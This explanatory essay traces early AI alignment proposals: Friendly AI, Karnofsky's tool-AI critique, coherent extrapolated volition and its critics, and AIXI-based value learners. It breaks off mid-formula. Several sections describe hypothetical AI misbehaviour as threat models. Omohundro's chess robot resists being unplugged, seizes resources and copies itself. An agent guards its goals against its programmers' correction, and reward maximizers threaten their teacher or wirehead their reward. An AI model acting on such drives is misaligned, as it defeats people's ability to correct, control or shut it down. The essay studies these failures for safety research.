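# Early Friendly AI proposals and the case for tool AI

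## Friendly AI and the argument behind it

Friendly AI is a proposal to make a very powerful artificial intelligence safe by giving it goals that benefit people when it pursues them. The main rival proposal, which Holden Karnofsky set out in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012, is to build a powerful AI that has no goals and works out plans for people to read and carry out themselves.

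Friendly AI came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, supplied most of its ideas, many of them in essays for the discussion site Less Wrong. The institute set out to develop a theory of safe goals before anyone built a machine that needed one, and hoped to build the first such machine itself. It had a modest budget, which Karnofsky, who assessed the institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, put at $541,080 for 2009. It also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, which it sold to Singularity University in December 2012. As part of the sale, it agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name,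 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the next month.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at or above human level on all intellectual tasks. The same program could draft a contract and design a bridge. Narrow AI is capable in only one domain. Google Maps, Karnofsky's favorite example, plans routes far better than he can but can't help with other tasks.

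An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects and carries them out itself. For example, a program that trades shares on its own is an agent, unlike one that only prints a list of shares worth buying.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A delivery program might score an on-time parcel at 10, a late one at 4 and a lost one at 0. For each available action, an expected-utility maximizer multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the motorway has a 70% chance of getting the parcel there on time and a 30% chance of losing it, while the back road has a 40% chance of getting it there on time and a 60% chance of getting it there late. The motorway scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the back road scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 ×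 4 = 6.4, so the program takes the motorway. Anything the function leaves out, such as the danger to other drivers, has no effect on the choice.

The institute's reasons for expecting AGI to work this way came from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) relied on the expected utility theorem. As he stated it, any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. His example is a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, the traveler will pay for a ticket to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, ending up in the same place with less money. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the inconsistencies they happen to find. Omohundro expected a machine that could inspect and rewrite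 its own program to look for all of them, and so to come closer to the economist's ideal than any person or animal does.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those would design still better ones. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits inside two years, but if each takes twice as long as the one before, progress slows despite the same feedback. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes its usual outcome as machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. Writers also call the rise a hard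 takeoff when it leaves people no time to react. Whether the doublings would speed up or slow down is still an open question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers companies that automate their own AI research and finds that the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns.

### The argument in six steps

The institute spread its case over many essays and papers. The most compact version is the one Karnofsky wrote in order to criticize it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, reviewed a draft before Karnofsky published it. In paraphrase, it runs:

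1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an AGI, here meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function and will act to maximize it.
3. Its intelligence will make it so powerful that it can reshape the world to raise its utility, and people will be unable to stop it.
4. Its utility function therefore has to be in reasonable harmony with what people want. An AGI with such a function is "Friendly" and would change the world for the better. An "Unfriendly" one would, in effect, wipe humanity out.
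5. Without great care the function will be Unfriendly, because the things people value are a tiny part of all the things a machine could pursue.
6. It is therefore crucial to develop a theory of Friendliness in time for the first strong AGI. Whoever has the theory can build a Friendly AGI or pass the theory on to those who will.

The institute's supporters sent Karnofsky to a survey by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), for a fuller statement of the argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, an intelligence explosion has a good chance of producing vastly superhuman AI. They think an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would be an enormous benefit. Much of their support for step 3 is that a program, unlike a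 human brain, can move to faster hardware, run as thousands of copies, and be edited directly.

Step 6 is urgent because of step 3. Engineers usually find their mistakes by running a system, and then fix them. If nobody can stop the first AGI once it is running, its designers cannot count on being able to fix its goal later, so they need to get the goal right from the start.

Step 2 assumes that AGI will be an agent, and the later dispute is about this assumption. The step requires more than a utility function that describes the system's behavior, since Karnofsky points out that one can be fitted to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. The function must drive the system, so that it searches for whatever would increase its utility and then does that. Steps 3 to 5 all describe a machine of this kind. Muehlhauser and Salamon do mention a machine that only answers questions, which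 they treat as an AI of limited ability with dangers of its own, but Karnofsky found that the rest of their paper assumes agency. He rejected that assumption and proposed an alternative he called tool AI.

### Why a harmless goal might not make a harmless machine

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a machine whose only goal is to play chess would come into conflict with people. Almost any goal makes certain intermediate steps useful to a capable enough system, and these steps are much the same whatever the goal is. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them, rather than instincts or emotions.

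Self-protection is the simplest of the basic AI drives. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, and it expects to win five a day. If its owner plans to unplug it tonight, spending today preventing that would lose it five wins but gain it about 1,800 over the following year. Given that choice, a robot that maximizes this utility prevents the unplugging. It doesn't need to fear death, and its owner's wishes don't affect the decision because the utility function gives them no weight. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the point by saying that a machine meant to play good chess should try to stay on, since it plays no chess when it is off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew followed this without trouble, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to object.

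The same argument applies to resources. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with nearly every goal, so a maximizer has a reason to gather more of them, and its goal includes no built-in reason to avoid harming others in the process. Omohundro expected the chess robot to break into other computers and copy itself there.

Omohundro also expected such systems to improve themselves. A better learning method helps at every later moment, so it is unusually valuable to a system with long-range aims. He doubted that designers could prevent self-modification by locking the program away from its own code or by giving it an aversion to changing that code. If self-modification serves its goal, a capable system will try to get past the lock. A system with the aversion could build a second machine to do the forbidden computing, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and change that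 instead.

For the Friendly AI program, the most important drive is the one to protect the utility function. A change to the function changes everything the system does afterwards, and the system judges the change by its current function. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. By the agent's current standard, that future is about as bad as possible, so it has a strong reason to guard against the persuasion. The same reasoning applies to a programmer who wants to correct a mistake in the goal. This is a second reason, besides the machine's power, to get the goal right at the start.

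Omohundro lists three exceptions, in which an agent could benefit from changing its own utility function. The function could refer to its own stored value, so that the agent scores well by rewriting it. It could take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. And an agent in a conflict could gain by adding a preference for costly revenge and showing its rivals that it had done so, since the threat would then be credible. He thought the first two were unlikely in practice and found the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting.

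A related failure depends on how the designers define the goal. If the robot's utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, the easiest way to raise it is to write a larger number into the register and never play again. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats ignored food to press a lever that stimulated the pleasure centers of their brains. Omohundro argued that defining utility by events in the world, such as games actually won, avoids the problem.

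All of this applies to systems whose options reach beyond their task. An ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves, which do not include pulling out the plug. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of possibilities its programmers defined, so more computing power would not lead it to step outside that space. Omohundro's robot differs by definition. As Karnofsky noticed, the 2008 paper begins by stipulating that an artificial intelligence has goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". The drives therefore follow from step 2 and cannot serve as evidence for it.

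### Why a simple goal leaves most things out

Step 5, that a goal will be Unfriendly without great care, rests on a claim about human values. Yudkowsky made this claim in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with a story about a narrator whose aged mother is inside a burning building. The narrator uses a wheelchair and cannot go in, but owns a device called an Outcome Pump.

The pump contains a small time machine that resets the world, with a probability that depends on what happens, until an outcome occurs without a reset. If the user sets a 99% chance of a reset when a coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails. The pump has no mind and does not understand English, so the narrator has to define the wish in terms its sensors can measure. The narrator uses a photograph to identify the mother and makes a reset less likely the farther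 she gets from the center of the building.

The gas main explodes and throws the mother's body high into the air and away from the building, which is what the rule rewards. The pump has an emergency button for regretted wishes, and the pump strongly disfavors any future in which the user presses that button. A burning beam falls on the narrator before he can reach it, which also satisfies the rule.

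Patching the rule does not help much. If the narrator forbids outcomes in which the building's materials scatter, the mother might instead fall from a second-story window and break her neck. A human rescuer needs no instruction about gas mains, because nobody who cares about the woman would consider blowing her up, and the person making the wish does not think to exclude it for the same reason. Distance from the building was a stand-in for what the narrator wants, which is for her to be alive, unhurt, and preferably not terrified. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky goes on to harder cases, such as trading a convicted murderer's life or every copy of a Bach fugue for hers, or a rescue that gains her only eighteen months. Most people have some answer to such questions, and any of those answers might affect which rescue is best. He concludes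 that no wish is safe if it is smaller than "an entire human morality", which would take a long but finite description.

The story contains no AI, but *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 page for general readers, explicitly applied it to AI by reprinting the story's conclusion with "AI" in place of Yudkowsky's "genie". The pump's important similarity to the AGI of step 2 is that it brings about the highest-scoring outcome without first showing its owner the plan.

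The essay concerns how much information has to go into a system's preferences, as opposed to its beliefs, before it will deliver what people want. Readers have often taken it as a prediction that a machine would be too stupid to know what people mean. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a 2024 comment on the essay, saying he had always expected a superintelligence to know all about human wishes. He used 13,333 bits as a stand-in figure for the information needed, and added that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose much the same problem. The essay does not claim that transferring this information is hard, and leaves open the possibility that people could type in 13,333 answers to yes-or-no questions.

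Other commenters replied that language models trained to follow instructions already did much of what people intended, rather than merely understanding it. This reply bears on how hard the transfer is, at least for the models of that time, but does not affect the claim about quantity. No such models existed in the 2000s. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, called coherent extrapolated volition, was to have the AI work out human morality from facts about people, rather than to write all of it out by hand.

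## Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004 to 2012

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a procedure for working out what humanity would want an AI to do. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal for a Friendly AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which does not cover how to build such an AI. Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good aim was theoretically harder than keeping an aim stable while a machine rewrites itself, but easier than designing a goal system that does not wipe out humanity by accident.

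### Why not a moral code?

Other people's proposals for machine morality usually consisted of a short list of principles, which Yudkowsky compared to the Ten Commandments. Like wishes made to the Outcome Pump, such lists leave out most human concerns and rely on a listener who already shares them.

Yudkowsky represented human values as a sum of components, U1(x) + U2(x) + ... + U245(x), where 245 was an illustrative number. A machine given ten principles has rough copies of the first ten components and ignores U11 to U245 when it acts. If the principles include safety but not liberty, the machine may lock people up to keep them safe.

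In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm imagine giving several moral theories to a "Golem Genie" that has unlimited power and takes its instructions literally. A genie told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one perfect moment. A genie told to minimize suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires might find it easiest to rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm use these cases to prompt intuitions and concede that the cases cannot show that every moral theory would fail.

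Yudkowsky's other reason was that the programmers might be wrong about morality. A maximizer protects its utility function, so a mistake in the code could last forever. Most people once thought slavery normal, and he expected that some ordinary practice of today, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school, would come to look as bad. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would refuse to adopt his values. The best advice they might accept was to distrust their present opinions and take everyone in the world into account, so he followed that advice himself.

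### How the procedure works

Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, the one he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows where it is and still gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. CEV applies the same idea to all kinds of wishes and to everyone.

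The AI starts with a model of each person's mind and predicts how that person's wishes would change under four improvements:

- **Knowing more.** Fred learns where the diamond is.
- **Thinking faster.** Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, the same person would prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
- **Being more the person one wishes to be.** Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. The model shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.
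- **Growing up further together.** People change one another's minds, so the model has to include their conversations and influence as well as their private reflection.

Yudkowsky used three measures to judge how far to trust a prediction. Spread is the prediction's uncertainty, as when the AI can give only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, since he would agree to it as soon as someone told him about the diamond. He would agree to a medium-distance wish only after long education and argument, and he would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and gave no formulas for them.

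The AI then compares everyone's extrapolated wishes and acts only where they strongly agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thought this was a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but not to fill people's lives with it. Where the predictions vary widely, the AI leaves the options open. If they are too chaotic to use, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guessing.

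### A starting point that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called the extrapolating procedure a "dynamic" and described CEV as an initial dynamic, whose main job is to find out what should come after it. Humanity's extrapolated wish might be for a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a legislature or no AI of any kind. The programmers therefore need only a procedure good enough to find a better one.

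This is also why he did not propose giving each person a separate AI that follows their own volition. A collective procedure can decide to hand control to individuals, but individuals who each control only their own share cannot rewrite the rules between them, so any early mistake in those rules would be permanent.

Two days after finishing the essay, Yudkowsky realized he had confused CEV as an initial dynamic for choosing a future with CEV as a pleasant future to live in, and he declared the essay obsolete. The rules for weighing agreement suited a place to live, but in an initial dynamic they could force a compromise at every revision and make it hard to move away from the programmers' first design. He made the rules optional, left the old text in place, and warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

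Some of the safeguards are part of the extrapolation, which predicts later regret and changes the rules before it occurs. Others depend on people. Until the AI's final launch, the programmers may switch it off but may not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who reviews the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it. Judging would be difficult, because even a good future would contain something shocking. Yudkowsky points out that an American of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including changes that were moral progress.

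If the answer is no, the programmers may change the definition and try again, but he would allow them only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log2(3), or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and by then they would be picking a result they liked. All these precautions protect against a badly chosen goal, but they assume a machine that stops when it should and reports its predictions honestly.

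### The evidence from psychology and neuroscience

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented the idea to researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave morally. He argued for building a system that discovers which goals people would, on reflection, want machines to have, rather than programming it with a particular ethical theory. He compared this approach with other designs for artificial moral agents and described the parts of CEV that nobody had yet specified.

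Muehlhauser and Helm added experimental evidence that people cannot simply report their values. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Few of the men noticed the swap. The rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and one praised the woman's smile even though the woman he had actually chosen looked solemn.

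In another example, surgeons had disconnected the hemispheres of a patient's brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, he got up and walked away. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the word. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and often get them wrong.

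They saw evidence in neuroscience that desires themselves are complicated. In primates, the firing rates of certain neurons track how much the animal expects to value each available action. More than one system contributes to that value. A "model-free" system repeats actions that brought a reward before, while a "model-based" system represents goals and works out how to reach them. The value of an object also changes with attention and with whether the animal seems to own it.

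Their remedy was an ideal-preference theory, which philosophers had developed well before CEV. Such a theory defines what is good for a person as what that person would want under better conditions, such as full information. If Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, an AI that serves her present desires must fail one of them. Extrapolating her desires might remove the conflict. Extrapolation might also bring different people's wishes closer together. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus, Abir wants to worship Allah, and both come to believe that neither exists, their wishes may converge to some degree. Muehlhauser and Helm speculated that each person's model-based system may even contain a consistent utility function, which the cruder systems obscure.

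The experiments support Muehlhauser and Helm's criticism of moral codes better than they support the remedy of extrapolating people's preferences. A man who defends a photograph he rejected does not report his own preferences reliably, which is a reason not to ask him to write them down. But he would behave the same way if he had no settled preference for a machine to find. Muehlhauser and Helm did not claim to have settled this, and they listed the choice of extrapolation method and the amount of convergence among their open questions.

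### Would people's wishes agree?

Yudkowsky expected some agreement because many disputes rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since the two sides in a feud want opposite things, while goodwill toward everyone adds up. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI was to fail openly rather than force an answer. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry quotes his explanation that "coherent" refers to the parts of the result the AI may act on and does not guarantee that the whole will cohere. His 2016 restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that nearly everyone might agree that an AI should not turn them into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

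Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own name, reject the expectation behind CEV that people reasoning under ideal conditions would end up with a single ethics. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They also think it doubtful, since many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. Societies hold together anyway, through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Leibo and colleagues would have AI systems follow the norms of the communities they work in, with authority divided among many centers. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also drops the assumption that human flourishing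 has a coherent endpoint, and aims for a mixed collection of actors with many different goals.

CEV needs less agreement than the axiom assumes, because it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But the less they agree, the less it would do. An AI that prevented extinction and little else would leave most decisions to the sort of institutions that Leibo and colleagues describe. Their evidence is about real people, so it cannot settle what idealized people would want, which nobody has been able to observe. They also object that CEV puts a person's predicted wishes ahead of the ones that person expresses, and this objection applies no matter how much the predicted wishes agree.

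### Could a majority do something terrible?

Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be kind after extrapolation, and that the other 80% might then permit anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, or might vote to exclude the kind minority. He still refused to put a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also thought that a programmer who adjusts the result until it looks right has taken over humanity's decision. He instead proposed a Last Judge, who could stop a terrible outcome without designing a better one.

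*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes the kind of fixed limit that he ruled out. If idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people. The paper would forbid this regardless of anyone's extrapolated wishes, because it requires every system to be accurate, honest and competent and to follow predictable rules. It defends these four requirements as conditions that almost any goal needs in order to succeed, and the extrapolation already depends on accuracy and competence. Honesty is harder to defend this way, since the paper concedes that it is not guaranteed to serve every goal. Requiring honesty is therefore a moral choice by the designers, though a much smaller one than a complete moral code, and people can check today whether a system complies.

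### Who counts as a person?

Yudkowsky proposed to start with the billions of people alive when the AI begins, and to let them decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Wei Dai, a contributor to Less Wrong, wrote a short story, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, about how to exploit this rule. The story is set in 2045, when the Singularity Institute is a week away from running CEV. Its rival Dr. Evil cannot build an AI in time, but he can scan his brain and store it as a computer file. If uploads count as people, a trillion copies of his would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight.

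He has storage for only a few hundred copies. A trillion identical copies would compress to little more than the size of one, but CEV might count them as one person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have nearly everything in common, so the compressed archive just fits in his storage.

Readers suggested repairs, and other readers found problems with them:

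- **Count only the people alive at some earlier date.** This stops Dr. Evil, but the date is arbitrary. Groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000 gain from a count in 2000 and lose from one in 1900.
- **Weight people by their hours of unique experience.** A copy with one hour of its own then counts for 1/300,000 of a person who has lived 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. Seven billion such people have about 2 quadrillion hours between them, so Dr. Evil could still win with a few quadrillion copies.
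- **Discount people who want the same thing.** If the first counts fully, the next counts for a tenth, the one after for a hundredth and so on, the total never exceeds 10/9 of a person. The same rule could turn an ordinary human majority into a minority.
- **Include every possible human mind.** Wei Dai replied that this needs a definition of "human". If the programmers pick a typical mind as the standard, their pick determines the result. If they average the people who exist, Dr. Evil can shift the average with his copies.

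Yudkowsky's usual solution is to let humanity correct the programmers' mistake in the next round. That does not work here, because copies of Dr. Evil would by then outnumber everyone else. The programmers therefore have to decide what counts as a person before they extrapolate anyone's wishes.

### How to add up what people want

Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveler. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always avoid such circles and also meet a few conditions that seem fair. One condition is that no single person dictates the result. Another, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that whether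 the group prefers A to B does not depend on what anyone thinks of C.

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Muehlhauser, posting on Less Wrong as lukeprog, replied that Arrow's result applies to rankings, whereas brains record how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, and that this strength has a natural unit, the number of times a neuron fires per second. Wei Dai answered in the comments that rankings were never the main problem. Multiplying every number in someone's utility function by ten leaves that person's choices unchanged, but makes the person count for ten times as much when an AI adds everyone's numbers together. The scale a brain happens to use is no moral reason to give its owner more weight. Another commenter added that people able to modify themselves could multiply their own numbers by 100 to gain votes.

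An obvious repair is to score everyone's preferences on the same scale, from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. Suppose three friends are choosing between Thai food, pizza and going hungry. Two of them score Thai at 1, pizza at 0.9 and going hungry at 0. The third, who is allergic to Thai food, scores pizza at 1 and the other two at 0. Pizza wins by 2.8 to 2. If going hungry, which nobody wanted, is removed, pizza becomes the worst option for the first two friends. Their score for it falls to 0 and Thai wins by 2 to 1, so the repair violates the condition about irrelevant alternatives. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) cites a 1977 proof by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler that, given a further condition of continuity, Arrow's problem extends to strengths of preference in general.

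In the discussion below *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if an AI simply added up everyone's utility functions, and why he should care. He doubted that independence of irrelevant alternatives was a moral requirement. In an auction where everyone has the same amount of money, someone might fairly have to pay to block an option, and that option would then affect the result even though it lost. This is a good answer to Arrow's theorem, because the theorem is only as compelling as its conditions. Wei Dai's problem remains, because somebody still has to choose the scale, which Yudkowsky agreed was the big issue.

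### Goertzel's alternative

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to extrapolation itself. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) he rewrote the story of Fred and Steve as a story about marriage. Fred has decided to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by the match, so it concludes that he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any machine that treated him this way. He thought part of being Fred was finding out such things for himself.

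Goertzel's alternative leaves people's present goals and beliefs as they are and looks for a single set that summarizes them. This set should be logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and as similar as possible, on average, to the sets that people hold. He thought that programmers could test a simple version with the tools of 2010. The result would depend on choices such as how to average the similarities and how to weight the four criteria. He considered this a merit, because different groups could use the method to produce a family of goal sets and argue over which to adopt. He strongly suspected that CEV would depend on similar choices once someone specified it as precisely. He also had some experimental grounds for distrusting gradual improvement. When he used a reasoning program to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time, the beliefs sometimes ended up very far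 from where they began, even when there was a consistent set close by. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* entry, he renamed the idea coherent blended volition in 2012 because readers had confused aggregating with averaging.

CEV as Yudkowsky described it might well leave Fred's engagement alone, because he wanted it to set a few background rules for the world, not manage individual lives. But Goertzel's method can preserve moral errors. In a society that accepts slavery, the set of goals most similar to everyone's will probably accept it too. Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* concedes that the method would adopt more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He was counting on the set of goals to improve as people did.

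### Could anyone build it?

Nobody knew how to compute an extrapolated volition in 2004, and nobody has learned how since. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless to write the computation as an ordinary program, and that an already intelligent AI would have to learn the task. The AI would need models of people accurate enough to predict their mature opinions, but not so detailed that the models became conscious people. He hoped rough models would be enough in emergencies. If the AI were 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, it would not need to predict how any particular person would vote. He admitted that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results, and asked readers to raise the matter again in a year.

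By 2016 he no longer recommended CEV for a first attempt. Arbital's restatement describes CEV as one of several unsolved problems that build on each other. CEV would require an AI that understands what its users mean, and that AI would require a system that learns goals. The institute had begun work on learning goals, or value learning, by 2011. He thought that if AGI was 20 years away or less, the first system should carry out some limited task that removes the immediate danger. Everyone could agree in advance to try CEV with the second.

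In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the same page about a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of combining people's wishes. In that scheme, people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides it. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that such a hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good, and that the other 99% would choose heaven. For the majority, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled the scheme out. He also wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans" to attempt anyway, however long they had to think about it.

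## Machines that learn what to value, 2011 to 2012

CEV described what a Friendly AI should aim for, but it was not a formula a machine could maximize. In 2011 and 2012, Daniel Dewey, Bill Hibbard and Paul Christiano each wrote a goal in mathematical form. Dewey and Hibbard built on AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, and replaced the part that defines its goal.

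### AIXI

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line:

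```
aₖ = arg max   Σ    ...  max   Σ    (rₖ + ... + rₘ)   Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
          aₖ  oₖrₖ        aₘ  oₘrₘ                    q
```

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
- q is a program that could be running the environment. The last sum covers only the programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.
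- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations count for much more than complicated ones.
- Each Σ adds up the possibilities written below it. Each "max" assumes that the agent will pick its best action when that cycle comes, and "arg max" returns the best action for the current cycle.

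AIXI adds up the reward in every possible future, weights each future by the programs that would produce it, and takes the action with the highest total. It learns by excluding programs that conflict with what has already happened.

No computer can run AIXI, because it requires a sum over all programs that no procedure can compute exactly. Hutter also designed a bounded version that does at least as well as any program of length l that takes time t per cycle, but it needs time on the order of t × 2^l. Even for a program of 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times t. A much rougher approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Theorists still use AIXI as an upper bound. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter defined in 2007, though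 that measure isn't computable either.

### Why a reward maximizer would seize its rewards

AIXI maximizes only the sum of its rewards, rₖ + ... + rₘ. If a teacher presses a button to reward it for winning at chess, the sum counts button presses, so AIXI could get the same reward by winning games or by threatening the teacher. Hutter includes manipulating or threatening the teacher in his list of open questions about an AIXI robot, and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he calls this a general problem with any intelligence superior to ours.

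He was less worried that AIXI would tamper with the reward signal itself. He thought it would probably avoid this, as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued the opposite in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its rewards. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarizes their reasoning. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent assigns probability p to the box's existence, using the box is worth at least p per cycle on average, since a working box supplies a constant reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), where r is the average reward the agent can earn without using the box if one exists. If r is 0.6, the box is the better choice once p passes about 71%, and an agent that explores its surroundings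 can raise p close to 1. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

Hutter's comparison with drugs depends on the agent neglecting its own survival. An agent that fixed its reward at 1 and also guarded its power supply would collect the maximum in every remaining cycle, and could not do better by playing chess. Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted such agents, but because they might never become superintelligent. A reward maximizer has no model of itself, so it cannot protect or improve its own hardware. They therefore set reward maximizers aside and assumed an AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs, citing Dewey and Hibbard for the design.

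### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the reward in two stages. The first agent has a fixed utility function U over its whole history h, meaning everything it will have done and observed by the end of its life. It picks the action a that maximizes

```
Σ  P(h | past, a) × U(h)
h
```

where P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and the action. The agent judges every future by the U it has now. If U counts chess games actually won, seizing the reward channel gains it nothing.

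But somebody has to write U, and Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump was about how much a hand-written goal leaves out. Dewey's second agent, the value learner, therefore starts with many candidate utility functions and a rule for judging how likely each one is to be the right one. It maximizes

```
Σ  P(h | past, a) × Σ  P(U | h) × U(h)
h                   U
```

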